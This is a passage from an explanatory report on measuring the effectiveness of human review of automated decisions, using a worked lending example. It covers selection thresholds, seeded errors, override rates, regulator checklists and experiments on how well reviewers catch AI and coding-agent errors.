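| | Review all cases | Review selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Time for each | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
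| Share of errors among reviewed cases | 100% (240) | 80% (192), assumed |
| Detection rate, assumed | 40% | 70% |
| Errors corrected | 96 | 134 |
| Escaped errors | 144 | 106 |
| New errors, assuming false overrides on 2% of correct cases | 155 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 299 | 182 |

On these assumptions, full review leaves the lender with more wrong decisions than the 240 it would have made without reviewers. This is because the 2% false override rate applies to 7,760 correct decisions, while the 40% detection rate applies to only 240 wrong ones. Full review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly override fewer than about 1.2% of the correct decisions they see. For selective review, the limit is about 3.5%.

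These results depend on two assumed rates: the share of errors that fall in the selected cases and the share of those errors that reviewers detect. If the lender chose its 4,000 cases no better than chance, they would contain 120 errors, and reviewers with a 70% detection rate would correct 84, fewer than the 96 under full review. If the selected cases contained 80% of the errors but the extra six minutes did not help, detection would stay at 40% and reviewers would correct 77. At a 70% detection rate, the selected half must contain at least 57% of the errors to match full review. If it contains 80%, detection must reach 50%.

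The gains are also unevenly distributed. Under full review, each person the system treats wrongly has a 40% chance of a correction. Under selective review, 192 of them have a 70% chance and the other 48 have none. A lender could defend this by noting that the average chance rises to 56%. This will not satisfy someone who thinks every applicant is owed a human review, particularly if the 48 turn out to share a trait such as recent arrival in the country.

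### Choosing the cases

The selection can start by sorting types of decision into risk tiers before any individual case arrives. Arthurs uses three tiers. In the lowest, the system decides alone because the pattern is stable and the harm from a mistake is under control. In the middle tier, the system recommends and a named person owns the decision. In the highest, people make the decisions because the organisation has chosen not to hand them over, for reasons such as precedent or serious consequences. The lender might let its system move most payment dates, give loan decisions to a named officer with the system's advice, and leave the decision to take a borrower to court entirely to people.

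The lender cannot decide how to spend the 800 hours using tiers like these alone, because all 8,000 loan decisions would fall in the middle tier. It has to divide them further by the probability of an error and the harm an error would do. Suppose the system wrongly decides 10% of a group of small loans, where each error costs £200, and 2% of a group of car loans, where each error costs £4,000. The expected harm is £20 for each small loan and £80 for each car loan. If reviews of both take equally long and catch errors equally well, the lender should review the car loans first, even though the system is right about them more often.

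Some errors are much easier to price than others. The lender's accounts show what it loses on a bad loan but not what a wrongly refused applicant loses by having no car to get to work. If the calculation includes only the lender's own losses, it will direct reviewers towards checking approvals rather than refusals. The law also limits how far a lender can match review to risk, because applicants whose cases no one reviews still have the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision.

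Within a tier, the usual way to select cases for review is a confidence threshold. The system estimates the probability that each decision is right, and cases below the threshold go to a person. To set the threshold, the lender takes past cases with known correct answers and calculates how many would need review, and how many errors would remain, at each possible threshold. It picks the one that achieves the required reliability with the least review, then tests it on a separate set of cases, because it might suit only the peculiarities of the original ones.

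Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turned this procedure into a general method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for use. The team, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In a typical case, an agent searches a patient's record to find out whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It gives a verdict with supporting evidence and a stated confidence, and a rule then determines whether to accept the verdict or send it to a clinician. The researchers looked for the cheapest rule that met a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on cases they had held back.

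Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 8,000 decisions, the difference would be 768 reviews, or about 154 hours at 12 minutes each. The most likely explanation is that Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong, so clinicians reviewed fewer correct ones. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer Sonnet 5, and an organisation that set the same review percentage for both models would have reviewed more Sonnet 5 cases than necessary or missed its target with GPT-5.4.

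The percentages themselves are not a guide for lenders. A target of 76% allows almost one verdict in four to be wrong, whereas the lender's system is right 97% of the time before anyone reviews its decisions. Chatrath and colleagues' method also uses a model of human oversight as an input, so the percentages hold only if real clinicians perform as that model assumes.

A confidence threshold sends cases to review based only on the system's chance of being right. Learning to defer, a machine learning technique, also uses the reviewer's chance of being right. Developers train the system on past cases for which they know both the right answer and what a human reviewer decided. For each new case, the system then estimates its own chance of being right, m, and the reviewer's, h. It passes the case to the reviewer if h − m is greater than c, which represents the cost of a review.

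Suppose the system is 90% likely to be right about one applicant and a reviewer is 98% likely, because the file contains a letter about a gap in income that the system cannot interpret. For a second applicant, whose credit history is very short, the system is 65% likely to be right and the reviewer 60%. A threshold of 80% would send the second applicant to the reviewer and accept the system's decision on the first. A deferral rule that uses review only when the reviewer is more than, say, five percentage points more likely to be right would do the opposite. The second applicant would benefit more from a request for further documents than from a second opinion on the same file.

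Deferral needs data that the lender may not have. The lender does not know whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it cannot be sure how often its reviewers judged them correctly. The data can also become outdated when reviewers change. A system trained on the decisions of experienced officers who had 15 minutes per file will send too many cases to human review if the lender later replaces those officers with new recruits who have six minutes.

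### Confident errors and random samples

Both methods depend on the system having some sign that it might be wrong. Suppose an agent misreads a monthly income of £3,000 as £30,000. Every later calculation follows correctly from the wrong figure, and the system approves the loan with near-certainty because it uses the same figure to calculate its confidence. If a credit agency merges the records of two people with the same name, the system may refuse the one who has never missed a payment, again with high confidence. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would send reviewers more borderline cases without catching either mistake.

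A confident error may also look normal to a reviewer. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a paper from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, that AI systems can produce wrong answers that look exactly like correct ones. A reviewer could spot the inflated income only by opening the payslip.

Agents can also fail without raising an alarm. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but an agent, tool or automated checker flagged a problem in only 31%. Reviewing only flagged runs would have left more than two-thirds of these failures unreviewed. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample excludes successful ones, so the study cannot show how often agents notice their mistakes in general. It does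 show that the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a run went well.

A lender that reviews only low-confidence cases will not discover this problem from its own records. Its log will contain corrections only for those cases, because nobody reviewed the confident ones. A manager could easily take the log as proof that the threshold works and raise the share of cases that skip review. The lender can detect the problem by reviewing a random sample of confident cases, each with the same known chance of selection.

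Suppose the lender draws 800 of the 4,000 cases it did not select, and reviewers find no errors. If the true error rate in that group were p, the chance of drawing 800 correct cases in a row would be about (1 − p)^800. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.37%. The lender can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 0.4%, which could still mean about 15 errors among the 4,000. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer, so a sample of 300 with no errors would put the upper limit at about 1%.

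The strength of this evidence depends far more on the number of cases sampled than on the percentage. A random sample of 800 supports almost the same upper limit on the error rate whether it comes from 4,000 decisions (20%) or four million (0.02%). An insurer that reviews 10% of its decisions may therefore know a lot about common types of claim but almost nothing about rare ones. If only 40 of the lender's 800 sampled cases came from self-employed applicants, finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 7% for that group. The lender should draw extra cases from small groups to get a tighter limit.

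The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 70% of errors, a sample in which they find none supports an upper limit of 0.53% on the error rate. If they catch 40%, the limit rises to 0.93%. With loan refusals, the reviewer can offer only a second opinion. To get direct evidence, the lender would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants its system had refused and see whether they repaid, which could be expensive.

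In the worked example, a clean sample would be very unlikely. The 4,000 unselected cases contain 48 errors, so a random 800 would include nine or ten, and reviewers with a 70% detection rate would find about seven. Dividing seven by 0.7 and multiplying by five gives an estimate of 50 errors in the whole group. The lender could check the assumption that selection captures 80% of errors by comparing this estimate with the number of errors its reviewers found in the selected half.

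The sample would take 160 hours at 12 minutes per case. That is a fifth of the reviewers' time, and the rest would cover only 3,200 selected cases. The sample also does not count as human involvement in the cases it leaves out, under the ICO's rule on spot checks.

### Triggers for closer review

A threshold may stop working within months. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model's performance can decline as the incoming data change, while the usual technical indicators, such as memory use, stay normal. If an organisation rents a model from a cloud provider, the provider may also update it without notice. Badagi and colleagues recommend continuously running a fixed set of test cases for this reason.

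Triggers are conditions, set in advance, under which an organisation increases its review. Insurance Thought Leadership's examples include a change to the model or its data, a jump in overrides or complaints, unexpected differences between groups of customers, and a new product. Version 7.0 of the NAIC supplement also includes a question about which changes lead an insurer to revalidate a model or monitor it more closely. Arthurs adds that an organisation should be able to show the evidence behind any decision to reduce review, which guards against the gradual reduction from 10% to 5% in his example.

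The lender expects about seven errors in its monthly sample and could set a trigger to investigate if reviewers find 13 or more. At the same assumed rates, chance alone would set off the trigger about once in 80 months. If the number of errors in the unselected group doubled, the trigger would have about a 60% chance of going off each month, so the lender would probably notice within a month or two. A lower trigger would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

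There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work in practice. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms for responsible AI, including monitoring and audit tools, and found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them under realistic conditions. People must also be available to respond to a trigger. If the lender has already committed all 800 hours, doubling the number of reviews will halve the time for each one, just when the system has become less reliable.

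## The case for measuring results instead of activity

Full review and risk-based review differ over which decisions a person should see, but an organisation could follow either policy exactly without correcting a single error. A third approach is to measure what reviews, explanations and investigations achieve. The definitions of the three measures require an adequate explanation and an established cause, but an organisation's records may show only that someone opened the case, a letter went out and an investigator filled in a field.

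Suppose the invented lender improved all three figures it reports to its board. Its staff reviewed all 8,000 loan decisions, answered the 400 requests for an explanation within a day and entered a cause in all 20 failure files. All 240 wrong decisions could still take effect, the explanation letters could give false reasons, and the same failures could happen again next month.

### Green's case against oversight rules

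Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this argument about governments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and material on controversial risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Those seven suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh other information, but none defines "meaningful" precisely. Green argues that a definition is useful only if at least some of these abilities improve decisions. Most research, he says, suggests that they do not or that they are very hard to achieve.

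If reviewers can't catch a system's errors, requiring review can do harm by making the flawed system seem safe. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to correct them. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green replies that there is no reason to use a tool that cannot change any sentence, and that a court unsure of a tool's accuracy should not show judges its scores.

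Review rules also affect who takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, not the technology, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

Green would require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Under a similar rule, the lender could count human reviews as a safeguard only after showing its board that reviewers catch errors.

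The complaint about definitions is weaker than it was in 2022, because the ICO's draft guidance now explains what makes human involvement meaningful. But its criteria describe the reviewer's authority, training and attention, and a reviewer could meet them all while missing most errors. Green bases his pessimism about reviewers on evidence, and he accepts that it is "an open empirical question" how far better training and design could improve oversight.

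### Conditions for effective review

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the debate has neglected the prior question of when oversight counts as effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk and set four conditions for the person in charge. Causal power means being able to change the outcome. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom can prevent. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A loan officer who can reject a recommendation but sees only a score has causal power but lacks epistemic access.

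On this account, a reviewer who misses errors may lack one of the conditions, and the organisation may be able to supply it, though the remedy can have side effects. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may leave a wrong output unchanged if they doubt they can justify changing it. A lender that requires written reasons only for overrides makes agreeing easier than overriding. It could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

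The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted the four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Much of the report lists assumptions about oversight that fail in practice, such as the belief that reviewers can always override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, so a coverage figure would have counted them as reviewers, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

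The four conditions do not produce a number. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. An organisation could also turn the conditions into another list of activities, such as training sessions held and override buttons installed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* avoids this by defining effective oversight by its result, a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three levels of ambition. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails. The second is error detection, which means spotting bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, which means relying on good outputs and correcting bad ones, ideally so well that people and system together outperform either alone. For the lender, outperforming the system alone means making fewer than the 240 wrong decisions it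 makes without reviewers.

### What an auditor would test

A control is any arrangement meant to prevent or detect errors. Auditors distinguish between whether a control would work if everyone followed it (design), whether the organisation has put it in place (implementation), and whether it worked as intended throughout the audit period (operating effectiveness). An August 2026 article on Mondaq applies this distinction to human review.

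If the lender's system misreads a payslip, human review can miss the error in three ways. The design fails if the instructions tell reviewers only to compare the score with a summary. Implementation fails if the instructions say to open the payslip but the reviewers' software does not display it. Operating effectiveness fails if reviewers can open the payslip but stop doing so when the queue gets long.

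The 75% coverage figure is weak evidence, mainly about operation. The Mondaq article points out that an approval record may show that someone approved a case without showing what information they had or whether they evaluated it independently. Better records still would not show whether review works, because reviewers can faithfully follow badly designed instructions. Testing whether reviewers correct known errors covers design, implementation and operation together.

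When a result is poor, the next step is to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides the reviewer's task into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The lender could check whether the payslip was in the file, whether the reviewer opened it and whether the reviewer understood the figure.

### Measures of results

Seven measures come closer to results than a count of reviews or completed files.

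| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on seeded errors | seeded errors that reviewers correct ÷ seeded errors in the queue | Realistic cases with known right answers |
| Override rate against error rate | overrides ÷ reviewed decisions, compared with system errors ÷ reviewed decisions | An independent estimate of the error rate |
| Share of overrides later found correct | overrides found correct ÷ overrides with a known result | Later outcomes, or a second opinion from someone who has not seen the first |
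| Correct judgements abandoned | correct first judgements dropped after a wrong output ÷ correct first judgements that a wrong output contradicted | A judgement saved before the output appears, and the right answer |
| Reversals on appeal | decisions changed on appeal ÷ appeals decided | Appeal outcomes and the history of each case |
| Time until a defect is found | date of discovery − date of the first affected decision | Logs that show when the defect began |
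| Recurrence after a fix | fixed failures that recur within a set period ÷ fixed failures | Consistent labels for failures, and time to follow them up |

### Seeded errors

Suppose the lender adds 100 invented applications to a month's queue, each with a wrong decision attached, and reviewers correct 60 of them. The measured detection rate is 60%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. With only 20 seeded errors, the range would be roughly 40% to 80%. If the lender also added 100 applications with correct decisions, to test for false overrides, reviewing all 200 would take 40 hours at 12 minutes each.

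Security screeners are already tested this way. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one. A loan application is harder to fake than an X-ray image, because the payslips, bank statements and credit history must all agree. A lender that uses fake applications must also ensure that none leads to a real payment or a search on a real person's credit record.

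Adding wrong cases to test reviewers can change how well they review. Adding 100 to the 6,000 cases that reviewers normally see raises the share of wrong decisions from 3% to 4.6%. The EDPS notes that reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare, so the extra errors may keep them more alert than usual. This benefits applicants if the lender adds errors all year. If it does so for one month a year, the result may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in the other eleven.

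Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio for measuring this in software security, and it can be adapted to loan reviews:

**ρ = reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ their miss rate on independently seeded errors**

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers miss seeded errors and the system's own errors equally often. If the lender's reviewers miss 30% of seeded errors but 60% of the system's own, the ratio is 2, and their 70% detection rate on seeded errors overstates their 40% detection rate on the system's own. To calculate the ratio, the lender could put old cases that the system is known to have decided wrongly back in the queue. But someone has already noticed those errors, so they may be easier to find than the ones that remain undetected.

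### Override rates

The number of overrides does not show how many were right, but comparing it with the number of system errors gives the minimum that were false. If the lender's reviewers override 300 of 6,000 decisions, at least 120 of the overrides must be false, because the system made only 180 errors. Even if the override rate equals the 3% error rate, all 180 overrides could be false.

The same calculation applies to VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. By departing from the other 5%, they could have caught every error if the system was wrong in 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of the errors if it was wrong in 20%. The agreement rate does not show how often the system was wrong, and the EDPS says only that the rate may reflect trust in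 the tool but also raises doubts about how independently officers judged.

Signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies to oversight, helps explain why override rates can differ between equally skilled reviewers. A reviewer needs some ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, and must also decide how much evidence justifies an override. The theory measures ability as follows:

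**d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose one team corrects 70% of errors and changes 2% of correct decisions, while a second corrects 85% and changes 6%. Both have a d′ of about 2.6, so they are about equally good at distinguishing errors from correct decisions, but the second team overrides on weaker evidence.

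| Result for 6,000 reviews with 180 errors | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 126 | 153 |
| False overrides | 116 | 349 |
| Override rate | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 170 | 376 |

Without review, 180 decisions would be wrong. The second team corrects 27 more errors than the first but also makes 233 more false overrides. Its results are better only if a missed error does more than about 8.6 times as much harm as a false override. That might be true when the decision concerns a child at risk, but it probably isn't for most loans.

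Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are in effect automated, which pressures reviewers to disagree. Green objects that this hides the underlying problem. He argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides before anyone will trust it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The share of overrides later found correct directly measures whether disagreement helped. If 60 of the lender's 120 overrides were right, the share is 50%. But the lender can observe repayment only where a reviewer changed a refusal to an approval, and perhaps not for a year or more. Some good risks also default, so a single default does not prove an override wrong, and the lender would have to compare groups of similar borrowers. The measure also leaves out missed errors, so a reviewer who corrects one glaring mistake and accepts everything else scores 100%.

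### A judgement before the output

Reviewers who see the system's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. Sterz and colleagues therefore suggest letting them reach their own view before the output appears, an approach Green also considers promising. The EDPS recommends that auditors examine the order in which reviewers see information. Having reviewers form their own view first also lets the lender measure automation bias directly, because the record shows when a reviewer was right and then changed their mind.

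Suppose the lender tries this on 600 cases, 18 of which the system decided wrongly. The reviewers' first judgements differ from the system's in 60 cases, and later checks show that the reviewers were right in 15 of them. After seeing the output, they switch to the system's decision in 45 of the 60 cases. In nine of those 45, their first judgement was correct, so the measure is 9 ÷ 15, or 60%. They therefore correct only six of the 18 errors, although they had identified 15 on their own.

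Seeing the output still helped more often than it hurt, because the reviewers also dropped 36 of their 45 mistaken objections. A lender that told reviewers never to change their minds would lose those corrections. Forming a first view also takes time, and reviewers under pressure may enter a guess just to reveal the output. The EDPS limits the suggestion to tasks that are not time-sensitive. The lender could use the method on a random sample and leave the rest of the queue as it is.

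### Appeals, defects and repeat failures

Appeals bring in information that reviewers may not have had, such as a letter explaining a gap in income. Suppose that 50 of the lender's 200 appeals succeed, a reversal rate of 25%. Appeals succeed against 20 of the 100 decisions that a person reviewed before they took effect, and against 30 of the 100 that nobody reviewed beforehand. The difference suggests that early review helps, although chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one month in ten.

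The reversal rate covers only decisions that people appeal, so it misses loans that were wrongly approved. A low rate could mean that the original decisions were sound or that appeal reviewers defer to them. To find out which, the lender would need to submit test appeals with known errors or have outsiders recheck a sample. Appeals also depend on the quality of explanations. Applicants can correct a wrong income figure if they learn that the system used it, but a vague or false reason gives them little to contest.

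The time taken to find a defect indicates how many people it affected. The lender makes about 267 loan decisions a day, so a defect that spoils 1% of them would affect about 107 applicants in 40 days. But this measure includes only defects that somebody has found. If the lender finds three defects, after 5, 12 and 40 days, the median is 12 days. If a thorough audit then finds a fourth that is 300 days old, the median rises to 26 days, and the lender appears slower because it audited more thoroughly. Reporting the age of each defect beside the median would show why the median rose.

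Tracking recurrence tests whether an investigation led to a working fix, which a completed "cause" field cannot show. If the lender fixes the failures in its 16 closed files and four return within six months, the recurrence rate is 25%. The rate depends on what staff count as the same failure, and a lender that labels each repeat as a new failure will report zero. Luck also affects the rate, because a failure that occurs at random about once every six months has a 37% chance of not occurring in the next six months even if the fix did nothing.

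Most of these measures require someone to establish the right answer, which takes far more work than counting clicks. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difference in effort among metrics for companies that automate their AI research. They consider it fairly feasible to track how researchers spend their time and where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Retrospective studies of how well oversight worked require the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. They also say there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

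### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS ended its 2025 report by calling for standard ways to measure how well human oversight performs. In May 2026 it published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess their own arrangements. In it, the EDPS proposes that institutions define key performance indicators for oversight, such as error detection rate and override frequency, report them periodically to management, and record and analyse every override. The EDPS shares Green's view of systems that need constant correction, and says institutions should not put such a system into production until they have dealt with the risks.

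The EDPS recommends seeding errors, which it calls "anomaly injections", only where this neither harms reviewers' performance nor affects individuals. It wants institutions to record how accurately and how fast reviewers respond. It also suggests testing reviewers periodically without the system's help. This would show whether they can still do the task themselves, which matters if the system has been doing most of it for years.

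Institutions would also audit a sample of decision logs, for example 10%, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. At the lender, that is 800 loan decisions a month. An institution that makes 200 decisions would audit 20, and finding no errors among those 20 would rule out only error rates above about 14%. The 2025 report recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

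The checklist proposes a root-cause protocol for use after a failure, leading to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". In the 2025 report's example, a controller misses a critical alert, and investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures did not help the controller respond in time. In Detroit, the same approach would have led investigators from the detective to the people who bought the facial recognition system. The EDPS also advises institutions to reassess their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete.

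For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check each case independently. If two reviewers each detect 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they detect 84%. The gain shrinks if the same misleading summary deceives both. Reviewers may also rely on each other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* identifies this risk in a hiring example, where two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The EDPS suggests recording how often reviewers disagree, which gives some indication of whether they are judging separately.

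The checklist is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS states that it is not designed for formal compliance assessment. It sets no minimum detection rate or acceptable range for overrides. Most of its items are activities, so an institution whose reviewers catch one seeded error in ten could truthfully tick the boxes for defining indicators, injecting anomalies and reporting to management.

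## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

At 75% coverage, 180 of the invented lender's 240 monthly errors reach a reviewer. Applicants benefit only if the reviewer notices the error and corrects the decision. Researchers have tested how well people do this or similar tasks in lending, hiring, programming and medical screening. Human involvement clearly helped in some experiments and made the results worse in others.

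### Bankers and recruiters advised by AI

The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to, with or without AI advice.

The team first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. To simulate borrowing, they received a loan worth about €4, which the game tripled, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and the "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each professional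 saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Roughly a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had the fair model's advice and a third had the generic model's. Each professional's pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair model showed no preference for women but were still biased by nationality. Those who used the generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women and Italians. They followed this model as readily as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

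The professionals did not follow either model very closely. The same team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, but those with a model earned no more than those without. Those with a model lost most of the benefit of its predictions and still adopted some of its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

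A person made every choice in this experiment, so human review coverage was 100%. The experiment cannot provide a detection rate, because discrimination appears as a pattern over many choices and no single choice is the wrong answer. The stakes were a few euros, and a banker might take more care over a real loan.

A more important limitation for anyone designing a review process is that the professionals had only the same information as the model, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it except their own preferences. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said that people are better than AI at judging an applicant's particular circumstances, but the experiment included no such circumstances. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

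### Averages across 106 experiments

Older research often finds that people add little to a good model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

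A company selling an AI tool to loan officers would naturally quote the first comparison, but a lender deciding whether to add reviewers to a system that already works needs the second. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the pool shows the difference on two tasks where the AI was equally accurate. It was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying images of birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was less than the AI's accuracy alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing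 when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

The lender's system is right 97% of the time. If its loan officers would be right less often on the same files, these averages suggest that having them review every file would make decisions worse. AI systems have improved considerably since 2023, so they probably now outperform people on more tasks than they did in these experiments. However, the results varied enormously between experiments, and in more than 95% of the combinations a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between person and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

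Most of these experiments also gave participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments and found that a typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (0.12), and in the others slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

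The gap between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the human-AI combination outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback it fell short by 0.31. A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations to believe, while without it an explanation only makes the answer more persuasive. However, this comparison is between different studies, none of which varied only feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

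A lender would struggle to give this kind of feedback on real loans, because it learns the right answer late or never. Feedback on seeded errors would be immediate, which is a reason to use them for training as well as measurement.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, people chose between fixed options. Someone overseeing an agent has to examine finished work instead, often without having followed how the agent produced it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks using an AI coding agent.

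In two of the six tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the last two, it produced a "silent defect", code that passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit its work.

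They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts, or 39%. Very few of the failures came from doing nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt progressed:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
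| Fixed the defect by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In 23 attempts, they only reran an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its work.

A billing task shows why general checks failed. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would notice it, because the balance would be above zero. Similarly, if a loan system counted a one-off bonus as regular salary, a loan officer would not find the mistake by checking the applicant's name and address against the file.

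A log of review activity would have shown 92% of these attempts as checked, more than twice the share in which the participant fixed the defect. Asking the reviewers would not have helped much either, because in 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. If the lender's reviewers had to certify each file as correct, their signatures might be little help in identifying which files still contained errors.

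Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Before starting the last three, they saw how their first solutions had fared. The share who did some extra checking hardly changed (92% and 91%), but more of them tested something relevant and understood what they found. The improvement is consistent with feedback helping, but practice could also explain it, since every participant received feedback.

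The tasks were short, the defects were planted, and detection varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not an estimate for programmers in general, let alone for loan officers. The experiment may also have been easier than real work because the agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, which gave participants good reason to look for errors.

### Expertise, time, information and order

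In the coding experiment, more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The bird and hotel experiments also fit this pattern, since people added most where they knew the subject best. An organisation that trains reviewers to use the software but not to assess a loan may therefore be training the wrong skill.

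The evidence on time is less clear. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent repairing the defect, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Participants also paused longer in their typing when they found the defect, probably because they were reading or thinking. A lender that measured reviewers by keystrokes or pages opened could reward the less effective ones.

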